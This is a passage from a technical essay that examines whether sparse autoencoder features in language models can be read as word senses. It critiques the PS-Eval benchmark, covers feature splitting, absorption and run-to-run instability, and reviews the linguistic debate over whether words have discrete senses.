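Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAE features distinguish word senses. Their benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which has the same meaning in 556 pairs and different meanings in the other 556. The researchers kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2.

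For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts in outer space and in "The space between his teeth". It counts as having the same meaning in the sentence about teeth and in one about an open space in the jungle. For each sentence, the researchers passed the model's activation at the target word through the SAE and noted the strongest feature. They then checked whether the two sentences had the same strongest feature:

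| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different top feature | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. There are as many same-meaning pairs as different-meaning pairs, so accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning, and F1 combines precision and recall.

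The researchers applied the logit lens to the top features' directions to see what those features represented. In the astronaut example, the highest-scoring tokens included "flight", "shuttle", "gravity" and "craft". In the teeth example, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The features seem to separate the two senses cleanly.

The paper's other two examples are less convincing. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". The researchers connect "park" with a social gathering, but these tokens look like endings for "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". For "save", they interpret the token "Cache" as referring to saving data, although the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer. The lens shows which tokens a feature makes more likely, and "flight", "shuttle" and "craft" can all directly follow "space",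 so the feature may represent continuations that happen to fit the sense.

### Results by dictionary size and activation function

The main experiments used SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. These are the accuracies for ReLU SAEs in two layers:

| Features in the dictionary | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
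| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

Larger dictionaries did better up to a point, and Minegishi and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal size. But with 1,112 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the differences between the largest dictionaries could be due to chance. The best result is only 17 percentage points above guessing.

The researchers also compared activation functions and ranked them by F1, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. The table shows the scores for layer 4 and adds an imaginary SAE whose top feature for a word never changes (the precision for ReLU follows from its other two scores):

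| Activation function | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TopK (*k* = 384) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Same top feature every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

JumpReLU scores the same as the imaginary SAE, which cannot distinguish any senses. TopK ranks lower even though its recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 50% for JumpReLU. F1 is therefore a poor basis for the ranking. However, TopK's advantage nearly disappears in layer 6 and with smaller values of *k*. The ReLU scores imply an accuracy of about 72%, but the paper reports 65.9% for its default dictionary size.

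Public SAEs, which other researchers had trained, did no better:

| SAE trained on | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

The GPT-2 SAE had the same top feature in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. For the other two models, the top feature gave almost no information about whether the meanings matched, since an accuracy of 51% or 52% is within the range of chance for a test of this size.

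### Layers, attention and the problem with specificity

The paper also reports that specificity rose from about the sixth layer onward. Within layer 4, SAEs trained on attention outputs had much higher specificity than those trained on the residual stream or MLP outputs. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish the senses of a word.

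That is plausible, since attention brings in the context, but high specificity is weak evidence for it. If an SAE's top feature were chosen at random from 24,576, the same feature would almost never come up twice, so specificity would be nearly 100%, recall nearly zero and accuracy 50%. The researchers make this calculation and recommend accuracy or F1 as a single measure, but they base their conclusions about layers and attention on specificity.

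Some of the increase seems unrelated to senses, judging by their other figures. Between layers 4 and 6, recall for the ReLU SAE fell from 90% to 81%, so pairs with the same meaning also became more likely to have different top features. Reconstruction also got worse in deeper layers, which could make the choice of top feature less consistent. The SAEs trained on attention output had a lower F1 than the others. Their features may track nearby words, which would lower F1 because two sentences about lenders can contain very different words.

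The paper's comparison between SAE codes and the model's own activations has a similar problem. For pairs with different meanings, the codes were farther apart in cosine distance than the activations, and the researchers take this as evidence that the SAE separates the meanings. The evidence would be stronger if the codes for pairs with the same meaning had stayed close together, but the comparison leaves those pairs out.

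By default, the researchers trained their SAEs on text from Word-in-Context, the same dataset they used for the test pairs. The SAEs had no access to the labels, but they could learn features that suit these particular sentences. SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall and lower precision. The public SAE for GPT-2 did about as well as the best of the researchers' own, so the training text probably does not explain the whole result for that model.

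### What the top feature leaves out

PS-Eval considers only the strongest feature, and the researchers acknowledge that this feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. The default ReLU SAE had 531 active features for an average activation, so the test ignored 530 of them. Having 531 active features is also far from sparse for a space of 768 dimensions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained other SAEs for the same model in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and these had between 35 and 44 active features.

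In the imaginary dictionary for "bank" with separate features for *f*, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the strongest feature is *f* for both senses, so PS-Eval counts an error even though the weaker features identify the sense perfectly. In the dictionary with one feature for each whole vector, PS-Eval counts a success, although that dictionary contains no more information.

This also explains how PS-Eval's positive result can be compatible with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that 18–36% of the features active for a word are sense-blind. They counted every feature active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of a word's senses. In layer 8 of GPT-2, their smaller dictionary averaged 18.6 such features per word, of which 2.7 were sense-blind. Two uses of a word can share those two or three features and still have different top features. They can also have the same top feature and differ in many of the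 others.

The two studies are hard to compare in more detail because they used different SAEs and words. If features for the word form tend to be strong, a few of them could produce many of the errors in PS-Eval. So could a feature like the one Ait Hou and Hwa found active on almost half of all inputs, if it were often the strongest. A version of PS-Eval that compared whole codes, or left out features shared by most words, would show how much sense information the top feature misses.

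### Features that split

Reading a feature as a word sense also assumes that the dictionary has about the right level of detail. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary. Its feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three, with one active for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

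Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, to study how dictionaries change with size. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some features improved it because they added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information that the smaller dictionary already represented in a different way.

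Some of the duplicates were combinations of several features from the smaller dictionary. Suppose a text mentions shapes of three kinds in three colors. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each color and one for each kind, so two are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary even though it adds no information.

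To take such combinations apart, the researchers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It used an average of four features to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model could pick out the original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

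A feature that is active for "bank" only in its lender sense could be the same kind of combination, made up of the word form and a financial topic. It would be a useful detector of the sense, but it would not show that the model itself treats the sense as a unit. The feature might exist only because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. A larger dictionary could split it into features for central banks, bank accounts and bank branches, for example. The number of features for "bank" therefore does not show how many senses the word has in the model. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible for building a sense detector but does not help to count senses.

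### Features with holes

A feature can also be inactive in cases that clearly belong to it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with "S" but was not active for "short". A more specific feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for starting with "S".

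The researchers tested whether the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature's direction mattered by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. The "short" feature had taken over part of the function of the general "starts with S" feature, which the researchers call feature absorption.

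The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. If the general and the specific property have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features are active at strength 1, their strengths add up to 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a strength of only √2 (about 1.41). Whenever the specific property occurs, the general one does too, so the SAE can lower the penalty by using the single feature in those cases and leaving the general feature inactive.

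Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that stayed inactive whenever the specific one was active, and a specific feature that pointed along the sum of both directions. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

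The experiments were about spelling, but word senses form the same kind of hierarchy. For example, "bank" has the lender sense in every occurrence of "Bank of England". If the SAE's dictionary has a feature for that name, the general lender feature may be inactive there, even though the name is one of the clearest examples of the sense. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the sense is absent. Researchers usually look at passages that strongly activate a feature, but those passages cannot reveal where it fails to activate. Finding these failures requires occurrences that people have labeled with the sense independently of the SAE. Making the dictionary larger to separate more senses could make the problem worse.

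### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear description may not appear in another run.

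In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. On average, a feature from one run had a match in about 75% of the others. The two studies used different models, and the larger one compared only decoder directions. It also used smaller dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

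The average combines two distinct groups of features. Many came back in nearly every run, and a smaller, unstable group came back in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. They were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

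A lender feature that reappeared in 90 of 95 other runs would be unlikely to be an accident of one run, and anyone who reads a feature as a word sense could check this. But features for rare senses are active less often, so they may well be unstable. Stability also does not prove that a feature is a unit in the model, because every run has the same bias toward sparse combinations.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs still lie in similar subspaces. Two runs may therefore learn different individual directions within the same space. One run might have separate features for the lender and building senses of "bank", while another has one feature for what those senses have in common and one for buildings. If so, the set of directions would be a better candidate for what the model represents than any single direction. But the effective dimension of the unstable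 features is about 59–65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, which is much too large to locate one word's senses.

### High scores from random networks

Many papers support their interpretation of SAE features with automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these scores depend on anything the model has learned. It compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of these models with random weights.

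In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. This may be because every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same vector, even in a random network. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word, and the description "the word bank" will predict that feature's activity very well. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

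The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, a rough sign that they were more abstract. In the random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A high score therefore does not show whether a feature represents the word "bank" or its lender sense.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In their least restrictive baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction that satisfies it can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction the SAE needs. When the random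 directions were fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still surprisingly high.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most frequent. The test is demanding because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another, but the results suggest that an SAE could reconstruct the hidden states of "bank" well and still have no feature for the riverside sense.

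A better test of a sense reading would keep the word the same and change its meaning, as PS-Eval does. It should also include a random network as a baseline. In such a network, the hidden state of "bank" still depends on the surrounding words, so some pairs with different meanings would have different top features even though the network has learned nothing about lenders or rivers.

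## Whether words have discrete senses to encode

PS-Eval relies on labels that mark two uses of a word as having the same sense or different senses. Premise 5 of the argument from vectors to senses also requires such divisions, because a readout can isolate the lender sense of "bank" only if the word has a definite lender sense. Linguists, lexicographers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether words in general have such senses.

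### Tests for separate senses

A word can cover different things without having different senses. "Aunt" applies to a mother's sister and to a father's sister, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), it has one general meaning that doesn't specify which. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 1997) describes the crossed-readings test as one of the more successful ways to tell generality from ambiguity. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can be true if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so "hand" is general. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" cannot mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous.

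Another test attaches two predicates to a single occurrence. If they need different senses, the result is often a zeugma, which sounds like a joke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being "in therapy and the Mafia". Here are both tests for three words:

| Word and senses | Can the readings cross? | Can one occurrence take both predicates? |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" (lender, riverside) | No: "Ellen went to a bank and so did Harry" | No: "The bank was muddy and charged high fees" |
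| "bank" (lender, building) | Unclear: "Ellen dislikes her bank and so does Harry" | Yes: "The bank on the corner charges high fees" |
| "mouse" (animal, device) | No: "Ellen bought a mouse and so did Harry" | No: "The mouse was hungry and needed a new battery" |
| "lunch" (food, event) | Yes: "Ellen enjoyed lunch and so did Harry" | Yes: "Lunch was delicious but took a long time" |

These judgments are intuitive, and some speakers will disagree with them. The two senses of "mouse" are related, because the device was named for its resemblance to the animal, but they behave like the unrelated senses of "bank". The tests therefore do not separate homonymy from polysemy. Reaction-time experiments support this conclusion. Michelle Liu (2025) reports in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, a review of this research, that the meanings of a homonym inhibit one another, whereas related senses often make one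 another easier to access. But distantly related senses, including many that come from metaphor, behave like the meanings of a homonym.

Kilgarriff has three objections to the tests. First, they need a sentence in which both uses have the same grammar, which rules out comparing "John ate" with "John ate the apple". An investigator who tries harder to find a suitable sentence is more likely to find one where the readings cross. Second, an odd sentence does not show where the oddness comes from. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds wrong, but giving "newspaper" separate entries for the copy and the company would start a list of entries with no obvious end. The oddness may come from how people interpret the whole sentence. Third, informants disagree with one another, and the same informant may give different answers for different sentences. According to the philosopher Andrei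 Moldovan, Viebahn argued in 2018 that several such tests are unreliable for polysemy in particular.

### One lunch, two senses

"Lunch" seems to have one sense by both tests, but it can refer to two very different things, food and an event. In "Lunch was delicious but took a long time", an example from Liu, "delicious" seems to describe the food and "took a long time" the event, although "lunch" occurs only once. This is called copredication, and it also occurs when we say that a book is interesting and weighs two kilos.

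Copredication has limits that are hard to state. "The chicken is chirpy and delicious" sounds odd. According to *Advances in the Logical Representation of Lexical Semantics* (2013), Liverpool can be a large city and vote Labour in one sentence, but it cannot be a large city and win the cup, though the paper warns that such judgments are open to dispute. Liu contrasts the acceptable "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" with an unacceptable version in which the school catches fire "when visiting the museum". Both sentences seem to be about a building and the people in it, so a list of compatible senses would not predict the difference.

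Philosophers explain the acceptable cases in several ways. One proposal is that "book" has a single sense and refers to a composite object with a physical part and an informational part, but this makes it unclear how many books are on a shelf that holds three copies of one novel. Liebesman and Magidor also think the word has a single sense in such sentences, but they attribute the flexibility to the predicates, so that a physical book can be interesting because of what is printed in it. Collins treats these sentences as zeugmas that people fail to notice. Ortega-Andrés and Vicente give a related account, in which selecting one sense of a polysemous word does not have to suppress the others. The two school sentences are evidence against this account as it stands.

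These explanations lead to different expectations for a language model. If "lunch" has one sense, a probe that separates food from events separates two aspects of that sense. If both senses are present, the hidden state could be 3*f* + *s*₁ + *s*₂, where *f* stands for the word form, *s*₁ for food and *s*₂ for event, all perpendicular and of length 1. A readout along *s*₁ − *s*₂ then gives 0, as it did for the undecided "bank", 3*f* + 0.5*s*₁ + 0.5*s*₂, although only "bank" still had to be resolved to one sense. Reading the directions separately gives 1 and 1 for "lunch" and 0.5 and 0.5 for "bank", but this distinguishes the two cases only if one knows how strong a fully present sense should be. Both predicates also come after "lunch", so a left-to-right model cannot use either of them at that word.

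### Kilgarriff's argument

The title *I don't believe in word senses* comes from a remark that the lexicographer Sue Atkins made at a workshop in 1994. Kilgarriff's argument has roughly five premises:

1. If word senses are basic units, there must be a criterion for when two uses of a word belong to the same sense.
2. Linguistic tests do not provide one. They work for clear cases such as "pike" and fail in the cases where a criterion is needed.
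3. Psychological experiments do not provide one either. People who have just heard "bank" recognize both "river" and "money" faster. In a context that suits only one of them, the other loses this advantage within about 50 to 200 milliseconds. This pattern might have identified ambiguous words, but a 1992 study of adjectives such as "firm" found something less tidy. The central meaning ("solid") stayed active even when the context favored "strict", but not the other way around. Results also varied a lot between words and between people.
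4. Dictionaries list discrete senses for reasons that have little to do with how words work. Readers use dictionaries to settle arguments, and publishers sell what readers expect. Lexicographers know that a different division would often have been just as good.
5. In practice, a lexicographer sorts a word's occurrences into clusters and then writes a definition for each cluster. The right clusters depend on the texts and on what the dictionary is for.

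Kilgarriff concludes that senses are abstractions from clusters of uses and exist only relative to a purpose. For example, about 97% of the 715 occurrences of "handbag" in the British National Corpus have the ordinary meaning. In some of the rest, a handbag is a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's, and in a few the word refers to a kind of dance music from around 1990. A general dictionary can leave out the music, but a dictionary of music journalism from that period would include it.

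The first premise may be too strict. Hills exist even though nobody has an exact rule for where one ends and the next begins. The conclusion is also milder than the title, because Kilgarriff accepts that "bank" and "pike" are ambiguous and that people would separate the two meanings of "pike" for almost any purpose. The argument casts more doubt on finer divisions, such as the one between a bank as an institution and a bank as a building.

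If a word's senses depend on the purpose they serve, predicting the next word may favor clusters that no dictionary has. For example, some vectors in Backpack models group a word's likely continuations regardless of its dictionary senses.

In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?*, Wilks replies to Kilgarriff's earlier work by arguing that trained people can label senses consistently, much as teams of lexicographers agree well enough to publish a dictionary. Wilks says Kilgarriff's data showed only that most words have some contexts in which people cannot assign a sense, and that people can be good at a task despite such cases. To handle vagueness, researchers can adjust the threshold that any labeling method needs for assigning a use to one sense rather than another, and see what works. Wilks adds that if senses were an illusion, dictionaries would mislead their users, yet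 people keep buying them.

The point about consistency is the strongest of these, but it does not contradict Kilgarriff's conclusion. Wilks says people can label the same text consistently with alternative sets of senses. People can therefore apply a list once they have it, but Kilgarriff asks whether any one list is right. Dictionary sales do not settle this, since premise 4 explains them without assuming that words have discrete senses.

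### Where people agree

Agreement on a word's senses depends on how fine the distinctions are. In *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, Kilgarriff notes that dictionaries very often give different sets of senses for the same word. One learner's dictionary has separate senses for a knife as a weapon and as cutlery, while another has a single sense for an object with a blade. The lexicographers who reviewed doubtful WordNet labels for Philippov and colleagues agreed only moderately, though agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

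Coarser distinctions are easier to agree on. In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) checked whether two major dictionaries listed a word's two meanings under separate entries (counted as homonymy) or under one entry (counted as polysemy). The dictionaries agreed on all but one of the 112 words in the final dataset ("drill"). But the words came from earlier experiments on ambiguity, so they were probably clearer cases than average. Trott and Bergen also dropped three words because neither dictionary separated the meanings. One was "novel", as in "best-selling novel" and "thick novel", which is the same kind of case as a book that is interesting and heavy.

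The researchers had 77 participants, recruited through a university, rate how related two uses of a word were instead of choosing a sense. The two sentences in each pair usually differed in a single word, as in "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". Ratings ran from 0 for totally unrelated to 4 for the same meaning (Rivière and Trott number the same scale from 1 to 5). The median rating was 4 for two uses of the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different senses of a homonym. On average, each participant's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the mean ratings of the others.

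The ratings for polysemous words varied much more than those for homonyms. People considered the chicken in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" closely related, but not the act in "desperate act" and "magic act". Even so, the dictionary categories explained 66% of the variation in the average ratings. Adding the distances between the words' vectors in BERT and ELMo raised this to 71%, so the distances captured some differences that the categories missed.

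This is good evidence that people's judgments are partly categorical, but the design may exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose two meanings for each word in advance. A study that also included uses between those meanings might find a smoother range of ratings. In experiments by Trott and Bergen (2023), a theory with both distinct senses and a continuous space of meanings explained people's behavior better than theories with only one of these.

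### Listed senses, a core meaning, or neither

Philosophers and linguists have proposed three main accounts of what people store for a word with related senses. Grindrod (2024) compares them in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* and asks which one a transformer implements.

On the sense enumeration account, the mental lexicon lists every sense of a word, so "book" and "bank" work the same way. Critics object that speakers feel a difference between the two words and process them differently, and that people can always create new related senses, so no list would be complete. On the core representation account, a word has one stored meaning that context modifies. That meaning could be too thin or too rich to serve as a sense by itself, or it could already be one usable sense.

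The meaning continuity account does not require a word's uses to share a core meaning. In this account, the uses of a polysemous word occupy a region of a continuous space, while those of a homonym are at two or more separate points. Meaning eliminativism is the most extreme version of the idea that each use gets its meaning afresh. It holds that people store no word meanings and interpret each use from what they know about the world or remember of earlier uses.

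These accounts are connected to a wider debate about how far context determines what a speaker says. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" seems true for some purposes and false for others. Contextualists think every expression can vary like this. Radical contextualists add that a word's stored meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. Semantic minimalists reply that sentences also have a literal content that stays the same across contexts.

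Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret language successfully and that the interpretation is in the hidden states. Attention changes the vector of practically every word in every context, as a contextualist would expect. But each word starts as a static embedding, which has the same number of dimensions as the hidden states and seems to carry meaning. In BERT, for example, the nearest neighbors of the static embedding for "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Grindrod concludes that transformers combine two accounts, in which the static embedding is a core and the hidden states that context produces from it occupy a region of continuous space.

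There are reasons to doubt both halves of this conclusion. A word's vector can change without its meaning changing. In Ethayarajh's measurements, "the" was among the words whose vectors varied most, though its meaning hardly changes from one sentence to the next. Two vectors can also have the same number of dimensions but represent different kinds of things, since hidden states in late layers largely represent the next word.

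The idea of a core is least convincing for homonyms, as Grindrod acknowledges. The nearest neighbors of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". This vector looks more like a mixture of the stone and music senses than a meaning they share. It is a core only in that the computation begins with it. The idea is more natural for "lunch", whose senses have more in common.

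*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) later tested the claim that static embeddings carry meaning. The study divided the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. It set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 of the remaining 126 as clear groupings by meaning, such as body parts, time zones and clothing. This counts against the eliminativist idea that the embeddings are only placeholders. But the method puts each vocabulary entry in exactly one cluster, so it cannot show whether an embedding encodes more than one sense.

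Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers whether word meanings could be combinations of sparse autoencoder features. The fact that the features add up to the right vector does not prove that they make up the word's meaning. If someone printed every English word on paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many words could be rebuilt from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. When an autoencoder processed "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of four notable features was for forms of the word "grow". Most of the meaning was therefore in one feature that was hardly simpler than the word itself.

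Grindrod instead defends a holistic view, in which a word's meaning depends on how close it is to other words. If this is right, a single vector has no sense on its own. The label "lender" would be shorthand for the vector's position among many others, and two models could represent the same meaning with completely different directions.

### Clusters, offsets or a continuum

Each account suggests a different arrangement of a word's hidden states:

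| Account | Expected hidden states | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed senses | Separate clusters with few vectors between them | Many clear uses between the clusters |
| Core plus context | A shared vector plus an offset for each use | Removing the shared vector makes no difference to later layers |
| Meaning fixed at each use | A continuum that follows the contexts | Gaps that remain when the contexts change gradually |

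The arrangements are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Any set of vectors can be written as their average plus an offset for each, so finding a common part does not support the second account unless the model uses that part. The simplified hidden states for "bank", 3*f* + *s*₁ and 3*f* + *s*₂, form two clusters and also share a core. Clusters are compatible with the third account too. People seldom write about anything halfway between a lender and a riverside, so the gap between clusters could come from the texts rather than from how the model represents meaning.

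Current measurements best fit a mix of discrete senses and gradual variation. BERT's vectors for "die" formed separate clusters but also varied gradually within one of them. In a 2020 study by Nair and colleagues, cited by Grindrod, BERT's average vectors for unrelated senses were farther apart than those for related senses. In Trott and Bergen's more tightly controlled sentences, distances in BERT and ELMo barely separated homonyms from polysemous words. Nair and colleagues used natural sentences, in which unrelated senses usually come with unrelated topics, so some of their distances may reflect topic. Trott and Bergen changed only a single word between sentences, which may give a model too little context to show a difference it can represent. Most of this evidence comes from BERT, not from left-to-right models.

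Uses that fit neither sense would be more informative. Kilgarriff discusses "sanction", which can mean punishment or approval. In a sentence that lists "enforcement, sanction, and perpetuation" among the functions of religion, it seems to mean something more general, like control. If a model's vector for this use were halfway between the two clusters, it could represent either that general meaning or an undecided mixture of punishment and approval. One way to tell is to check whether the model goes on to predict words that suit control in general, or words that suit only punishment or only approval.

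## When a vector can be read as one sense

People can tell the lender and riverside senses of "bank" apart with little trouble, so the word gives the argument from vectors to senses a fair chance. Its five premises have very uneven support:

1. Features are directions. Researchers can read and change many features along a single direction, so this is a reasonable working assumption. But a feature may need several dimensions, and the steering vectors that Hewitt trained had different effects at different lengths.
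2. There are more features than dimensions, so neurons mix them. The first half has good support for the residual stream. Many neurons do respond to several things, and Gurnee and colleagues regard one that was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven" as superposition in a real language model. But the second half does not follow from the first, and how far neurons mix features is disputed. Minegishi and colleagues follow the standard view that individual neurons represent multiple concepts, whereas Tigges and colleagues found one dominant role for most neurons in the model they studied.
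3. Few features are active at once. This is probably true relative to the total, but nobody has a reliable count. Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small have had anywhere from 35 to 531 active features. With random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical interference would be 0.21 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, compared with a signal of 1.
4. Some readout can isolate one feature. This is often true, even for two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9. No method guarantees it for a particular feature, though, and sparse autoencoders can reconstruct artificial data fairly well while missing most of the features in it.
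5. What the readout isolates is a word sense that the model uses. The other premises give this one no support, so someone has to show it for each vector separately.

The first four premises do not imply premise 5. Suppose they hold perfectly in a model that has one direction for the word "bank", one for financial topics, one for rivers and one for nouns, and that a simple readout isolates each direction. The model represents a lender by activating the "bank" and finance directions together, so every direction is monosemantic but none represents a sense of "bank". Conversely, a network with enough neurons could give the lender sense its own neuron without any superposition.

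Superposition and polysemanticity are reasons to be careful about reading single neurons, but they do not show that any other vector carries exactly one sense. A direction from a sparse autoencoder may mix fewer features than a neuron does but still more than one, or it may carry a single feature that is not a word sense.

### One sense, or a sense among other things

"This vector encodes the lender sense" can mean that the sense is recoverable from the vector, or that the vector represents only that sense. Let *f* again stand for the word form "bank" and *s*₁ for the lender sense, and let *t* stand for the topic of the text, all perpendicular and of length 1. The hidden state 3*f* + *s*₁ + 2*t* encodes the lender sense in the first way, because its inner product with *s*₁ is 1, but not in the second, because *s*₁ accounts for only 1/14 of its squared length, about 7%. Only the direction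 *s*₁ could encode the sense in the second way, and only if its strength depended on the sense alone.

How accurately a classifier can read a property from a vector does not show how much of the vector that property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), classifiers applied to vectors from the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores do not show which of the two contributes more to the vectors. *Beyond Decodability* therefore reconstructs the vectors from known properties.

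For "bank", a researcher could predict the hidden state from the word, its position, the topic and the likely next word, then add the sense label and measure how much the prediction improves. Even if the improvement were small, the researcher might still be able to read the sense from the hidden state with perfect accuracy. No improvement would suggest that the apparent sense was the topic or one of the other properties.

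### Six conditions and their tests

Before reading a vector as a sense, one should check six things:

1. People can tell the senses apart reliably. Several annotators should label the same occurrences without seeing the model's results, and agree. This is easier for the lender and the riverside than for the lender and the building, since a single "bank" can refer to both of those.
2. The model has the disambiguating context at that position. For a left-to-right model, annotators should see the text only up to and including the word. "The muddy bank" passes this test, and "The bank was muddy" fails it.
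3. The readout separates the senses when the word form stays the same. Both groups of test sentences must contain "bank", because a shared word can produce more overlap than a shared meaning, as Ait Hou and Hwa found. The sentences should also match in topic and grammar as far as possible.
4. Features that occur together interfere little with the readout. Ordinary texts are a poor test, since the lender sense and the topic of finance nearly always come together. A story about an investor who buys a river bank separates them.
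5. The readout holds on new sentences and for synonyms. After fitting it on "bank", one should freeze it and try it on "lender". If it responds just as strongly to "invoice", it probably reads the topic. If it responds only to "bank", it may be a good detector for that word without representing the meaning that the two words share.
6. Changing the vector changes the model's behavior for that sense and spares the others. Removing the lender direction should make "loan" less likely after a financial "bank" and leave "shore" alone after a riverside one.

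Ait Hou and Hwa report an effect of the last kind for "bank" in GPT-2. When they disabled neurons selective for the financial sense, the model became worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but not sentences about river banks. They give no figures for this word, and their combined results for 53 words were less clear.

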